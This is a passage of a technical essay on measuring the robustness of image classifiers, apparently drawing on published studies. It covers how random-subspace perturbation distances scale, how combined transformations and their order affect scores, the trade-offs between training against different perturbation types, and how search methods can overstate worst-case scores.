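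Take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and let *a* be 0.001. The pixels of a vertical picture add up to 33.024 and those of a horizontal one to 30.976, so the classifier switches at 32. Darkening each of the 1,024 pixels in a vertical picture by 0.001, a change nobody would see, is enough to cause an error. If the pixels change at random, most of the increases and decreases cancel in the sum. A typical random pattern has to change each pixel by about 0.032 to shift the total as far, which is 32 times as much, and 32 is the square root of 1,024. For linear classifiers in general, the researchers show that the distance to failure in a random direction is larger than in the worst direction by a factor proportional to √*d*.

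Most families allow more than one random direction but not every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) therefore lets the tester combine *m* random patterns in any proportions. These combinations form a random *m*-dimensional subspace, and the tester looks for the smallest change within it that causes an error.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance takes only a few lines to derive. The classifier computes *g*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and chooses its label by the sign of *g*. Suppose *g*(*x*) is positive. A step *r* changes *g* by *w*·*r*, so the shortest step that brings *g* down to zero points directly against *w*. Its length is the worst-case distance:

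*D* = *g*(*x*) / ‖*w*‖

If the step has to stay inside a subspace *S*, only the part of *w* that lies in *S* can help. Call this part *w*_S. The same reasoning within *S* gives

*D*_S = *g*(*x*) / ‖*w*_S‖ = *D* × ‖*w*‖ / ‖*w*_S‖

A random subspace favours none of the *d* dimensions. With *m* dimensions out of *d*, it captures on average a fraction *m*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. So ‖*w*_S‖ is about √(*m*/*d*) times ‖*w*‖, and

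*D*_S ≈ √(*d*/*m*) × *D*

The self-trained traffic-sign network takes colour pictures with 3,072 values. For a linear classifier with inputs of that size, the formula gives these factors:

| *m* | Factor √(*d*/*m*) | Range, with at least 90% probability | R for four invented pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 17 to about 1,800 | 100% |
| 12 | 16 | 10 to 34 | 75% |
| 48 | 8 | 6 to 11 | 50% |
| 3,072 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0% |

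The ranges follow from the bounds that Fawzi and colleagues prove. With a single random direction, the formula is only a rough guide because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. With about 250 or more dimensions, the distance stays within roughly 15% of the formula's value.

The last column shows the scores calculated from the distances. The four pictures have worst-case distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the family allows every step in the subspace up to a length of 2. With 12 dimensions, the formula gives failure distances of 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8. Only the first is within that limit, so R is 75%. With 48 dimensions, two are within it, so R is 50%.

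A hardly changes from row to row because a random step in a random subspace is a random step in the whole space, however many dimensions the subspace has. For steps of length 2, A is about 99.9% in every row, while R falls from 100% to zero. R falls because each added dimension gives the tester more freedom to line the step up with *w*, not because typical changes become more dangerous.

The first few dimensions shorten the distance to failure the most. Halving the distance takes four times as many dimensions, so the first 48 of the 3,072 reduce the factor from 55 to 8, and the remaining 3,024 reduce it from 8 to 1. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a small worst-case distance is also vulnerable to changes that are almost entirely random.

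### When the boundary is curved

Neural networks aren't linear, so their decision boundaries can curve. The formula still works if the boundary is nearly flat over the sideways distance a step travels. To reach the boundary in a random subspace, the step may have to travel sideways by about √(*d*/*m*) × *D*. Over a sideways distance *q*, a surface with radius of curvature ρ departs from a flat one by about *q*²/2ρ, which here is (*d*/*m*)*D*²/2ρ. This gap has to be small compared with *D*, so *D*/ρ has to be small compared with *m*/*d*.

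The condition in the 2016 paper has this form. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest of these radii. They require

κ*D* ≤ 0.2 × (*m*/*d*) / ζ₂

where ζ₂ is a safety factor that approaches 1 as *m* grows. Under this condition, the distance stays between about 0.88 and 1.45 times the linear formula for large *m*, again with high probability. The condition covers only the boundaries with nearby classes, one pair at a time. The sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

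The condition is demanding when *m* is small. For *m* = 48 and *d* = 3,072, the radius must be at least 320 times the worst-case distance, or about 620 times with the safety factor behind the 90% ranges above. For a single random direction, the radius must be at least 15,360 times that distance even before the safety factor, which is very large in this case. The theorem is therefore least informative about purely random noise, where the predicted gap is widest.

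The experimental results were closer to the formula's predictions than this would suggest. The researchers tested LeNet, a small early network, on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For each, they took 1,000 pictures, drew a new random subspace for every picture, and searched for the shortest harmful step both inside the subspace and in the whole space. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the formula predicted a factor of 10. The measured averages were 10.4 for both VGG networks, 10.5 for LeNet on digits and 11.0 for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

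Results for individual pictures varied most for the digits, with a standard deviation of about a third of the predicted value. This is plausible because a digit picture has only 784 pixels, and 1% of that is about eight dimensions. The tests did not go below 1%, except in single demonstrations. In one, VGG-F misclassified a cauliflower as an artichoke after each of three changes. The purely random change was clearly visible, while the change from a ten-dimensional subspace was much less visible.

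Fawzi and colleagues take the close fit as a sign that the boundaries are nearly flat. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked flat except at the corners between classes. They did not measure κ, which is difficult in so many dimensions.

Later measurements suggest that this flatness depends on which directions are tested. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined ResNets, a newer type of network, on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture they searched for the shortest step that caused an error, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions, rather than choosing subspaces at random. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. In normally trained networks, the changes became visible to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

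A linear classifier could not behave like this. With two classes, a step at right angles to *w* runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this kind of search would find at most nine harmful directions. Finding fifty directions in which the boundary is nearby means that it bends around the picture. Paiton and colleagues measured much stronger curvature in these deliberately chosen subspaces than in random ones, so their results are compatible with the 2016 formula for random subspaces but do not test it. Their average distances are also probably too short, because they left out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values, which could be up to 60% of the directions they sampled in normally trained networks.

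Larger pictures also have more dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced the same high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes and tested several types of network on each. The higher the resolution, the less distortion was needed to produce a fixed error rate. This fits the traffic-sign results under the L-infinity limit, where the network with the larger pictures did far worse. The researchers leave the cause open. Several theories attribute the effect to high-dimensional space itself, but they assume that the pictures of each class are spread fairly evenly through that space, and the study found them packed into ever smaller regions as the resolution rose.

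Neither 2026 study varies the size of a random subspace while keeping the picture size fixed. The 2016 measurements do, but on networks that are now more than ten years old, so √(*d*/*m*) is only a reasonable first guess for current vision models.

### Natural transformations are not random subspaces

Setting *m* in the formula to the number of parameters of a natural transformation is invalid for several reasons. Rotation has one parameter, so by this reasoning *m* would be 1, and the distance to failure for the self-trained network's inputs would be around 55 times the worst case.

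As the angle of a rotation grows, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original, so the picture follows a curved path through the space of possible images. A larger rotation is therefore not just a longer step in the same direction.

Natural changes can also be very large. If every value in a 32-by-32 colour picture drops by one brightness level, the step is about 55 levels long. If every value drops by 100, a person can often still recognise the picture, but the step is about 5,500 levels long. A factor of 55 offers little protection against a step 100 times as long.

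Most importantly, the direction isn't random. In the toy task with vertical and horizontal lines, an even change of brightness has only one parameter. The expected factor for a random direction would be 32, but the actual factor is 1 because the classifier adds up the pixels, which makes an even change of brightness the worst possible direction. A family with one parameter can therefore be as harmful, for its length, as one that can change all 1,024 pixels independently.

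Real networks have sensitive directions too. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes that they react more strongly to small changes in a picture's low frequencies, the patterns that vary slowly across it. A soft shadow or a gradual change of light is such a pattern, while random noise is spread over all frequencies. This may partly explain why adaptive brightness was so damaging in the traffic-sign tests, although Berghoff and colleagues did not measure frequencies.

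Training can also make a classifier unusually robust in a particular direction. Modas finds that networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't help distinguish the classes, and that data augmentation teaches them to ignore particular changes. This is consistent with the traffic-sign networks' high scores on rotation. But the robustness may not extend beyond the range of changes used in training. According to Modas, training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be enough to make a classifier robust to larger ones.

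Some structured families come close to the formula. Fawzi and colleagues built one from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed in a picture at random positions and sizes, with 228 times as many pixel values as word patterns. By mixing these patterns at different strengths, they found an invisible change that made the classifier label the picture "pineapple". They note that this family wasn't truly random, and suggest that the formula holds approximately for families that are statistically similar to random ones. That may be true of words scattered over a picture, but it isn't true of an even change of brightness.

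## Testing transformations in combination

A road sign in a camera picture may be off-centre, slightly too large and half in shade at once. Berghoff and colleagues therefore also tested their traffic-sign networks on pairs of transformations. The meaning of a pair's score depends on how the tester combined the two families of transformations.

### Unions and compositions

The union of two families contains every member of either one. A tester who uses the union of rotations and brightness changes may turn a picture or darken it, but never both. A composition applies a member of one family and then a member of the other, so the tester may turn the picture and darken it as well. Here are invented results for one stop sign, with three angles and three levels of brightness:

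| | −5° | 0° | +5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | correct | correct | **wrong** |
| Same brightness | correct | correct | correct |
| Brighter | correct | correct | correct |

The union covers only the middle row and the middle column, five pictures in all, and the classifier gets all five right. The composition covers all nine pictures, including the one the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is therefore robust to the union on this sign, but not to the composition.

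The middle row and column belong to the composition only because both families include "no change". When they do, the composition contains the union and the union contains both single families. Since a larger family can't have a higher true score,

R(composition) ≤ R(union) ≤ the lower of the two single scores

Scoring the union of two transformations takes no extra test runs, because an image is robust to the union exactly when it passes both single tests. A tester who kept only the two overall percentages can still work out a range for the union score. If 10% of images fail one test and 20% fail the other, between 20% and 30% fail at least one, depending on how much the two groups overlap, so the union score is between 70% and 80%.

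Testing a composition, in which one transformation is applied on top of another, requires new runs, and the number of pictures to test multiplies. At the speed VeriVis reached on VGG-19, testing brightness changes and rotations separately would take about 12 minutes per image. Testing all the rotations at each of the 200 brightness levels would take about 40 hours per image.

### Translation and scaling in the traffic-sign study

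For one pair of transformations, Berghoff and colleagues report robustness scores of 94.7% for translation (shifting the picture) alone, 93.0% for scaling alone and 85.5% for both together.

5.3% of images failed under at least one shift, and 7.0% failed under at least one change of size. Even if these two groups did not overlap, they would total only 12.3% of images, but 14.5% failed under the combination. So at least 2.2% of images passed every shift and every change of size separately, and failed only when the two were combined. If the test used the whole collection of pictures, that is about 270 signs.

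At least 2.2% of images fail only under the combination. If every image that failed under translation also failed under scaling, only 7.0% would fail under at least one of the two. The share failing only under the combination would then reach its maximum of 7.5%, provided that the combination contains both single families. A tester with the results for each image could calculate the exact share.

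A classifier can label an image correctly after either of two changes but fail when they are combined, even if the changes don't interact. A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points, the worst shift reduces the lead by 6, and the worst change of size reduces it by 7. The correct label still leads after either change alone, but if the effects add up, the two together reduce its score relative to the runner-up by 13 points, and the classifier chooses a different label.

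The changes can also combine to cut off part of the object in the picture, even when neither does so alone. A sign 24 pixels wide in the middle of a 32-pixel-wide picture has 4 pixels to spare on each side. Enlarging it by a quarter makes it 30 pixels wide, and it still fits. Shifting the original sideways by 4 pixels brings it just to the edge. Enlarging it and then shifting it by 4 pixels cuts off 3 pixels of the sign. A tester who has checked that people can read the sign at the limit of each change separately therefore has to check again with both changes at their limits.

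These failures occurred even though both networks had trained on combined changes. Their training used random crops resized to the input size, which enlarge a picture and move its centre at the same time.

The derivation assumes that all three scores come from the same network, images and ranges. The paper doesn't say which network they belong to. The 93.0% for scaling matches neither of the scaling scores given elsewhere in the paper, 89.0% for the self-trained network and 96.9% for the pre-trained one, but it is almost exactly their mean, 92.95%, so the three scores may be averages over both networks. The derivation would still work in that case, because an inequality that holds for each network also holds for their average. But if the combined test allowed larger shifts than the single test, the extra failures could come from the larger shifts alone.

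The single-transformation searches also need to be at least as thorough as the combined search. If the single tests missed failures on another 2.2% of images, the evidence for failures that need both changes would disappear. That evidence would be stronger than it appears if the combined test missed failures, because the true combined score would be below 85.5%.

### When a combined score rises

Berghoff and colleagues write that scores fell "in most cases" when transformations were combined. If the combined test includes every transformation from both single-family tests, its true worst-case score cannot be higher than either of theirs, so any measured rise must come from the search for the worst case.

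This can easily happen when a tester tries the same number of random settings from a much larger family. Suppose a classifier misreads a sign at 2% of sizes, but only when the sign isn't shifted. A test of 100 random sizes has an 87% chance of finding a failure. If the combined test also chooses among 21 shifts, only about one setting in a thousand fails, and 100 random tries have a 9% chance of finding one. The combined test will probably count this sign as robust. The tester can prevent this by adding every failure from the single tests to the combined test, which takes almost no extra computation and makes a false rise impossible.

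Combining transformations can truly raise the score if one of the families leaves out "no change". For example, if a test adds noise and then always blurs the picture at least slightly, the blur may smooth out noise that would have caused an error. Some images can then fail under noise alone but pass under the combination. The paper doesn't say whether each of its ranges includes "no change", so a reader can't tell which explanation applies to the exceptions.

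### What VeriVis counted

Pei and colleagues also used VeriVis to test pairs of transformations on the classifier MobileNet, choosing from average smoothing (a blur), brightness and translation. For each pair, VeriVis combined every critical value of one transformation with every critical value of the other. The researchers found more failures than the product of the counts for the single transformations, and concluded that combining transformations creates new failures.

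Multiplying the counts gives far too low a baseline. On average, 3.7 of the 9 smoothing settings failed, and 23.2 of the 200 brightness settings. The product, about 86, is the number of pairs in which both parts fail on their own. But a picture that is misclassified after a heavy blur will usually still be misclassified when it is also slightly brighter. A sensible baseline therefore counts a pair as failing whenever either part fails:

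| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs, 9 × 200 | 1,800 |
| Neither part fails alone, 5.3 × 176.8 | 937 |
| At least one part fails alone | 863 |
| Both parts fail alone, 3.7 × 23.2 | 86 |

The failure rate for a composition of transformations could be ten times the product of their separate failure rates even if every image that fails already failed under one of the transformations alone. A rate above the product therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformations interact.

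Even 863 is approximate, because it comes from multiplying averages over ten pictures. If both averages come from the same ten, the true baseline could be anywhere from 740 to 949, depending on whether the pictures that fail under smoothing also fail under brightness. The VeriVis results are enough to run a better test: for each picture, take only the pairs of transformations that both pass alone, and count how many fail in combination.

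A composition doesn't always contain each of its parts. With these families, it contains smoothing alone, because the brightness change can be zero, but it doesn't contain brightness alone, because the smallest smoothing window is 2 by 2 pixels and every picture gets some blur. The composition's true score therefore can't be higher than the score for smoothing, but it could be higher than the score for brightness.

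### The order of the changes

Many transformations give different pictures when applied in a different order. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have brightness values of 180 and 200. Adding 100 raises both to the maximum of 255, and then halving both values to reduce the contrast leaves them at about 128, so they no longer differ. If the tester halves the values first and then adds 100, they become 190 and 200, so they still differ.

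Each order of transformations defines its own composition, and the images one order can produce usually don't include all those another can produce. Five transformations can be applied in 120 orders, and six in 720. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with small changes to individual pixels, and searched for a harmful order as well as harmful settings.

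Their program chooses the settings by calculating which small adjustment to each one would most increase the classifier's error, making those adjustments, and repeating. The order of the transformations can't be adjusted gradually, so the program gives each transformation a weight for every place in the sequence and blends the transformed pictures according to these weights. It then changes the weights to increase the error, and finally converts them into a definite order.

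The learned orders increased the attack success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with random orders. This rate is the share of correctly labelled images for which the search finds an error, which equals 100% minus the measured R. A test that uses one fixed order can therefore give a noticeably higher score than one that allows any order.

Whether the higher score is too high depends on what the tester wants to know. A shadow falls on a sign before the camera's lens blurs the image, and the sensor then adds noise. Some orders may never occur on a road. *CARBEN* (2022), a companion demonstration that lets users change the order and see the classifier's answer, gives physical causes for some of the transformations, such as an adjusted aperture for brightness and a lens filter for hue and saturation. A tester interested only in such causes can fix the order to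 match the camera, and should state that order as part of the property being tested.

### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to another

A developer who sees a low score for one family will probably train the network on that family, which may lower its score for another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained why with an artificial task in which each "picture" is a list of numbers and the label is +1 or −1. One strong value often equals the label. There are also many weak values, each consisting of random noise shifted slightly towards the label.

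If 10,000 weak values each average 0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, their sum averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum then gives the correct label about 98% of the time. A classifier can rely on this sum or on the strong value.

An L-infinity limit of 0.04 per value hardly affects the strong value, but it allows a change of 400 in the sum, which is enough to move it from one label's average to the other's. An L1 limit restricts the total of all the changes, and a total of 2 can turn the strong value from +1 to −1 but moves the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier's average error under these two limits can be below 50%, the error of a program that always gives the same label. They prove nearly the same for L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, because moving the picture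 can hide the strong value among the weak ones.

Real pictures are much more complicated, and the researchers don't claim that the result must hold for them. They did find a milder trade-off in experiments. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks against L-infinity changes of up to 4 brightness levels, against rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels, or against whichever of the two was worse for each picture. The table gives the share of all 1,000 test images classified correctly, so unlike R it also counts images that the network got wrong before any change:

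| Trained against | Unchanged | L-infinity | Rotation and shift | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training against one family gave almost no protection against the other. Training against both worked much better, but on each family the network scored lower than a network trained against that family alone. If it had matched both of those networks, its union score could have been as high as 71.0%.

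The last row also shows how strongly failures overlap. Counting only images that the network labels correctly when unchanged, 17.9% of the test set fails under rotation and shift, and 23.5% fails under L-infinity changes. Only 27.4% fails under at least one of these, so 14.0% must fail under both. If failures for translation and scaling overlapped to the same degree in the traffic-sign study, about 8% of its images would fail under translation alone or scaling alone, and about 6% would fail only under the combination. This is a rough guess from different networks and transformations, but it suggests that the minimum of 2.2% is well below the true figure.

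Tramèr and Boneh then tested mixtures in which the two changes share a budget, for example half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted pixel change. For a linear classifier and two pixel limits, sharing gives the tester no advantage over the union. If the first type can reduce the classifier's lead by at most *a* and the second by at most *b*, a mixture with a share β of the first reduces it by at most

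β*a* + (1 − β)*b*

which is never more than the larger of *a* and *b*. The proof doesn't extend to rotations, whose effect isn't proportional to their angle. The measurements roughly follow this difference:

| Data and changes | Union | Shared-budget mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Handwritten digits, L-infinity with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

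The researchers count the first row as agreeing with the theory, although accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The other two rows show much larger losses. A full composition would allow the whole rotation and the whole pixel change together. It includes all these mixtures, so its true score must be at least as low as theirs.

The trade-off also appears when one side is an average-case measure. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) compared how often a label stayed the same after a random rotation or shift with worst-case robustness to pixel changes. On four image datasets, training networks on larger random rotations steadily reduced their robustness to pixel changes, and training on larger pixel changes made their labels less stable under rotation. Training for one and then the other didn't help, because the network lost much of its earlier gains. Gradual training that applied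 both changes to the same image, starting with mild ones, gave a better balance.

Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on combined changes. They report robust accuracy 15% to 22% higher than that of other adversarially trained networks when all their types of change were applied together. Training this way can therefore reduce the trade-off, but a developer who retrains a network for one family of changes should still repeat the tests for all the others.

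### Comparing scores for several types of change

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a more recent comparison of ten CIFAR-10 networks that, judging by their names, date from 2020 to 2023. All ten come from the L-infinity ranking on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Talluri also tested them under L1 limits and under L2 limits, which restrict the length of the step from the original picture. The average score over the different limits was 12.3 points below the L-infinity score, and the score for the worst limit was 23.5 points below it.

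Talluri bases the 23.5 points on the lowest of each network's separate scores, not on a union score, which counts an image as failing if any of the limits allows an error on it. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the network trained against both families has a lowest single score of 69.6% but a union score of 65.7%. The union scores of the ten networks can't be higher than their lowest single scores and are probably lower.

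The sizes of the drops are also hard to interpret. Talluri lists four or five strengths for each type of limit but doesn't state which produced the averages. That matters because a large L1 limit can make L1 the worst type for almost any network, while a small one can make it harmless. The abstract also gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but in the paper's results it is 11.2. The comparison is reasonable evidence that networks trained for one type of change do worse on others, which Tramèr and Boneh had already found. Its exact figures are too uncertain to predict how another network would do.

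Talluri's review also covers MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When scored on the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A program that gives every picture the same label would do better, because changing a picture would not change its label.

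## Searching for failures and knowing what was missed

A measured robustness score depends on how thoroughly the tester searches the transformation family for failures. A tester can try all three mirror images of a sign, but combining rotation with scaling and brightness changes gives far too many pictures to test. The tester then has to choose which ones to try, or find a proof that covers them all.

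### Five ways to look for a failure

| Method | What the tester needs | Work per image | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The classifier's labels | As many draws as the tester chooses | Failures are probably rare |
| Grid | The classifier's labels | Steps per parameter, multiplied together | No failure at the grid points |
| Gradient steps | Access to the network's calculations | A chosen number of steps | No failure at the settings tried |
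| Full enumeration | The classifier's labels and a list of all distinct pictures | One run for each picture on the list | The image is robust |
| Certificate | Details of the network, or a classifier built for the purpose | Depends on the proof | The image is robust |

Random draws are the easiest to set up. If an image has a failing share of *s*, then *k* draws find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. If *s* is 1%, it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. If *s* is one in a million, it takes about three million. A tester who sees no failure in *k* draws can be 95% confident that *s* is below about 3/*k*, but can't conclude that it is zero.

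The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, but adding parameters often makes *s* smaller, because a failure may occur only when several of them have particular values at once.

In a grid search, the tester tries evenly spaced values of each parameter in every combination. With 10 steps per parameter, *p* parameters give 10ᵖ pictures per image. The times below assume about 170 pictures per second, the speed at which VeriVis tested the classifier VGG-19, and 12,500 test images, roughly the size of the traffic-sign test:

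| Parameters | Pictures per image | Time per image | Time for 12,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.06 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 seconds | 20 hours |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 years |

Angle, size, brightness, contrast and shifts in two directions already make six parameters. Ten steps per parameter is also coarse. Over rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, it leaves gaps of 3.3 degrees, so the search misses a stop sign that is misclassified only at 11.3 degrees. Doubling the steps for all six parameters multiplies the work by 64.

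Hsiung and colleagues chose their settings by gradient search, which makes repeated small adjustments and needs far fewer runs. Each calculation covers every parameter at once, so 200 steps take about as much computation for 3,072 pixel values as for three geometric parameters. Gradient search is therefore the usual choice for families that change each pixel separately. However, it only follows the slope from where it starts. If the error falls between 0 and 5 degrees and then rises steeply towards 12, a search that starts at 1 degree will probably never reach 12.

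Testing every possible picture leaves no gaps, but the list of pictures must be short enough to check. VeriVis gets such a list for rotations by rounding every pixel to the nearest position. Many image programs blend neighbouring pixels instead, so even a tiny turn changes many brightness values slightly, and the list becomes far longer. The tester can then use a certificate, which is a single proof that covers a whole range of settings.

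### Certified, true and measured scores

A certificate never covers an image that isn't robust, provided that the proof is sound. A search never finds a failure on an image that is robust. For the same classifier, images and family, therefore:

certified score ≤ true R ≤ score found by search

Suppose a classifier labels 100 unchanged images correctly. The tester certifies 60 of them and finds failures on 25 others. The remaining 15 are undecided, so the true R is between 60% and 75%. A better proof can raise the lower bound, and a better search can reduce the upper one.

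An incomplete search can therefore only overstate R. How much this matters depends on which failures the search misses, and they may be the common ones. In the invented example below, the tester assumes that extreme changes of brightness are the hardest and tries only those and the unchanged picture:

| Brightness change | Probability in use | Tested | Stop | Give way | Speed limit 50 | No entry |
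|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0% | yes | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| −20 | 60% | no | **wrong** | **wrong** | correct | correct |
| 0 | 40% | yes | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| +100 | 0% | yes | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The search finds no failures, so the measured score is 100%. The true R is 50%. Two signs have a failing share of 60%, so average-case accuracy, A, is 70%. Anyone who reads the measured score as a lower bound on accuracy in use will be wrong by 30 points. The assumption about extremes isn't unusual, but it's a bad one for brightness, because Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which levels caused errors.

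Random draws from the distribution that defines A don't have this problem. Call that distribution D. An image with failing share *s*ᵢ survives *k* independent draws from D with probability (1 − *s*ᵢ)ᵏ. This is never more than 1 − *s*ᵢ, its chance of surviving a single draw. Averaging over all *n* images gives

expected score = [(1 − *s*₁)ᵏ + … + (1 − *s*ₙ)ᵏ] / *n* ≤ A

With one draw per sign, the expected score in the example equals A, which is 70%. With three draws it is about 53%, and with ten it is almost equal to the true R.

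This holds for the expected score, but a single small test can be misleading. With one draw for each of the four signs, there is a 16% chance that both vulnerable signs pass and the score is 100%. Over thousands of images, these chance variations mostly average out. The draws also have to come from D, because uniform draws over a wide range may rarely include the changes that are common on the road.

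A tester can get the same protection for any other search by also testing each image on one draw from D and counting any failure there. Extra tries can't raise a worst-case score, so the expected score is still at most A.

### What Engstrom and colleagues measured

Engstrom and colleagues (2019, first released in 2017) compared several of these searches in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They used handwritten digits from MNIST (28 pixels wide), photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 pixels) and photographs from ImageNet (299 pixels). The family allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width, or 3 pixels in each direction for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels filled the empty areas.

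For each picture, they tried one random change, the worst of ten random changes, a gradient search of 200 steps, and a grid. The grid had 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, which makes 775 combinations. These are the results for networks with standard training, as shares of all test images:

| Data set | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
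| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

A random change causes few errors on the MNIST digits, but the classifier gets nearly three quarters of them wrong for at least one change on the grid. R, the grid score divided by the accuracy on unchanged images, is about 26% for MNIST, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 41% for ImageNet.

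The gradient search did worse than ten random draws on every data set. On CIFAR-10, its "worst-case" accuracy was 62.7%, higher than the 60.9% under a single random change. As in the invented brightness example, a tester who relied on this search would have published a worst-case score higher than the average accuracy over the same family of changes.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why gradient search fails by plotting how the network's error changes with the angle and the shift. For the photographs, the plots have many low peaks, and the search can stop at any of them. For the digits, the plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the search has no direction to follow. Earlier work had found gradient methods reliable for small changes to individual pixels, because with thousands of pixel values there is usually some direction that still increases the error. Rotations and shifts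 have only three parameters, which leaves the search far fewer ways past a low peak.

The gradient search on ImageNet also apparently left out the unchanged picture. A network trained with random rotations and shifts scored 65.96% on unchanged pictures and 66.05% under gradient search, but a worst-case score can't be higher than the unchanged accuracy if "no change" is one of the options searched. Adding the unchanged picture to every search takes one extra run.

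The grid also misses failures, although the researchers treat its result as the ground truth. It tests angles 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart. The true scores are probably lower, and the plots support this because the angles that cause errors form scattered groups rather than one continuous range.

The researchers also tested shifts and rotations separately. On MNIST, the grid score was 89.8% for shifts alone, 71.0% for rotations alone and 26.0% for the combination. If the separate tests used the same steps as the combined test, the calculation used earlier for shifted and scaled traffic signs shows that at least 35.5% of the digits failed only when they were both shifted and rotated.

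Rotating or shifting a picture can push part of the object out of the frame, and an error caused by the missing part isn't necessarily a flaw in the network. The researchers repeated the test with networks trained on pictures that had a wide black border, so that nothing was lost. The grid score was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it fell to 15.4%, so missing content doesn't explain the low scores.

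They then combined rotations and shifts with pixel changes under an L-infinity limit, using gradient search for the pixel changes and either random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The accuracy losses from the two kinds of change roughly added up. Training against pixel changes alone gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. The grid score rose from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

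Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures helped much more on CIFAR-10, where the grid score rose to 58.9%, than on ImageNet, where it rose only to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture raised these scores to 69.2% and 52.8%. Combining this training with a majority vote over the network's labels for several randomly changed copies of each picture gave the best results, about 82% and 56%.

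### The VeriVis comparison for brightness

Pei and colleagues compared VeriVis, which tests every possible setting, with a gradient search for brightness changes between −100 and 100. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failing settings, depending on the system tested. Each count is an average over ten pictures.

The factor doesn't apply to the robustness score. A gradient search looks for one bad setting per image, and one is enough to make the image non-robust. The comparison would affect R only for images where VeriVis found a bad setting and the gradient search found none, and the published counts don't separate these. However, the missing settings matter a great deal to someone who wants to measure the share of settings that fail or collect failures for retraining.

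There is also little reason to use gradients for uniform brightness, since VeriVis can test the whole family in a few seconds per picture.

### Tests of newer networks

The networks in the 2019 study are now outdated, but later work has tested newer ones in similar ways, mostly for shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized 1,000 ImageNet pictures to 256 pixels and cut out a 224-pixel window. Moving this window imitates a small turn of the camera, because one strip of the scene leaves the picture and another enters. They limited the test to pictures in which the object stayed fully visible.

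They included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large networks trained on huge image collections for general use, as well as ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional design, and the older ResNet-50. The table gives the share of pictures that kept the same label, right or wrong:

| Network | Random shift, size 9 pixels | Worst shift, size 1 pixel | Worst shift, size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
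| OpenCLIP | 90.5% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 96.3% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 95.9% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

The gap between random and worst-case results is still there, though it is much smaller for the two best networks. DINOv2 gives a different label under some one-pixel shift for 6.5% of the pictures, so a grid with gaps of 12 pixels can miss failures.

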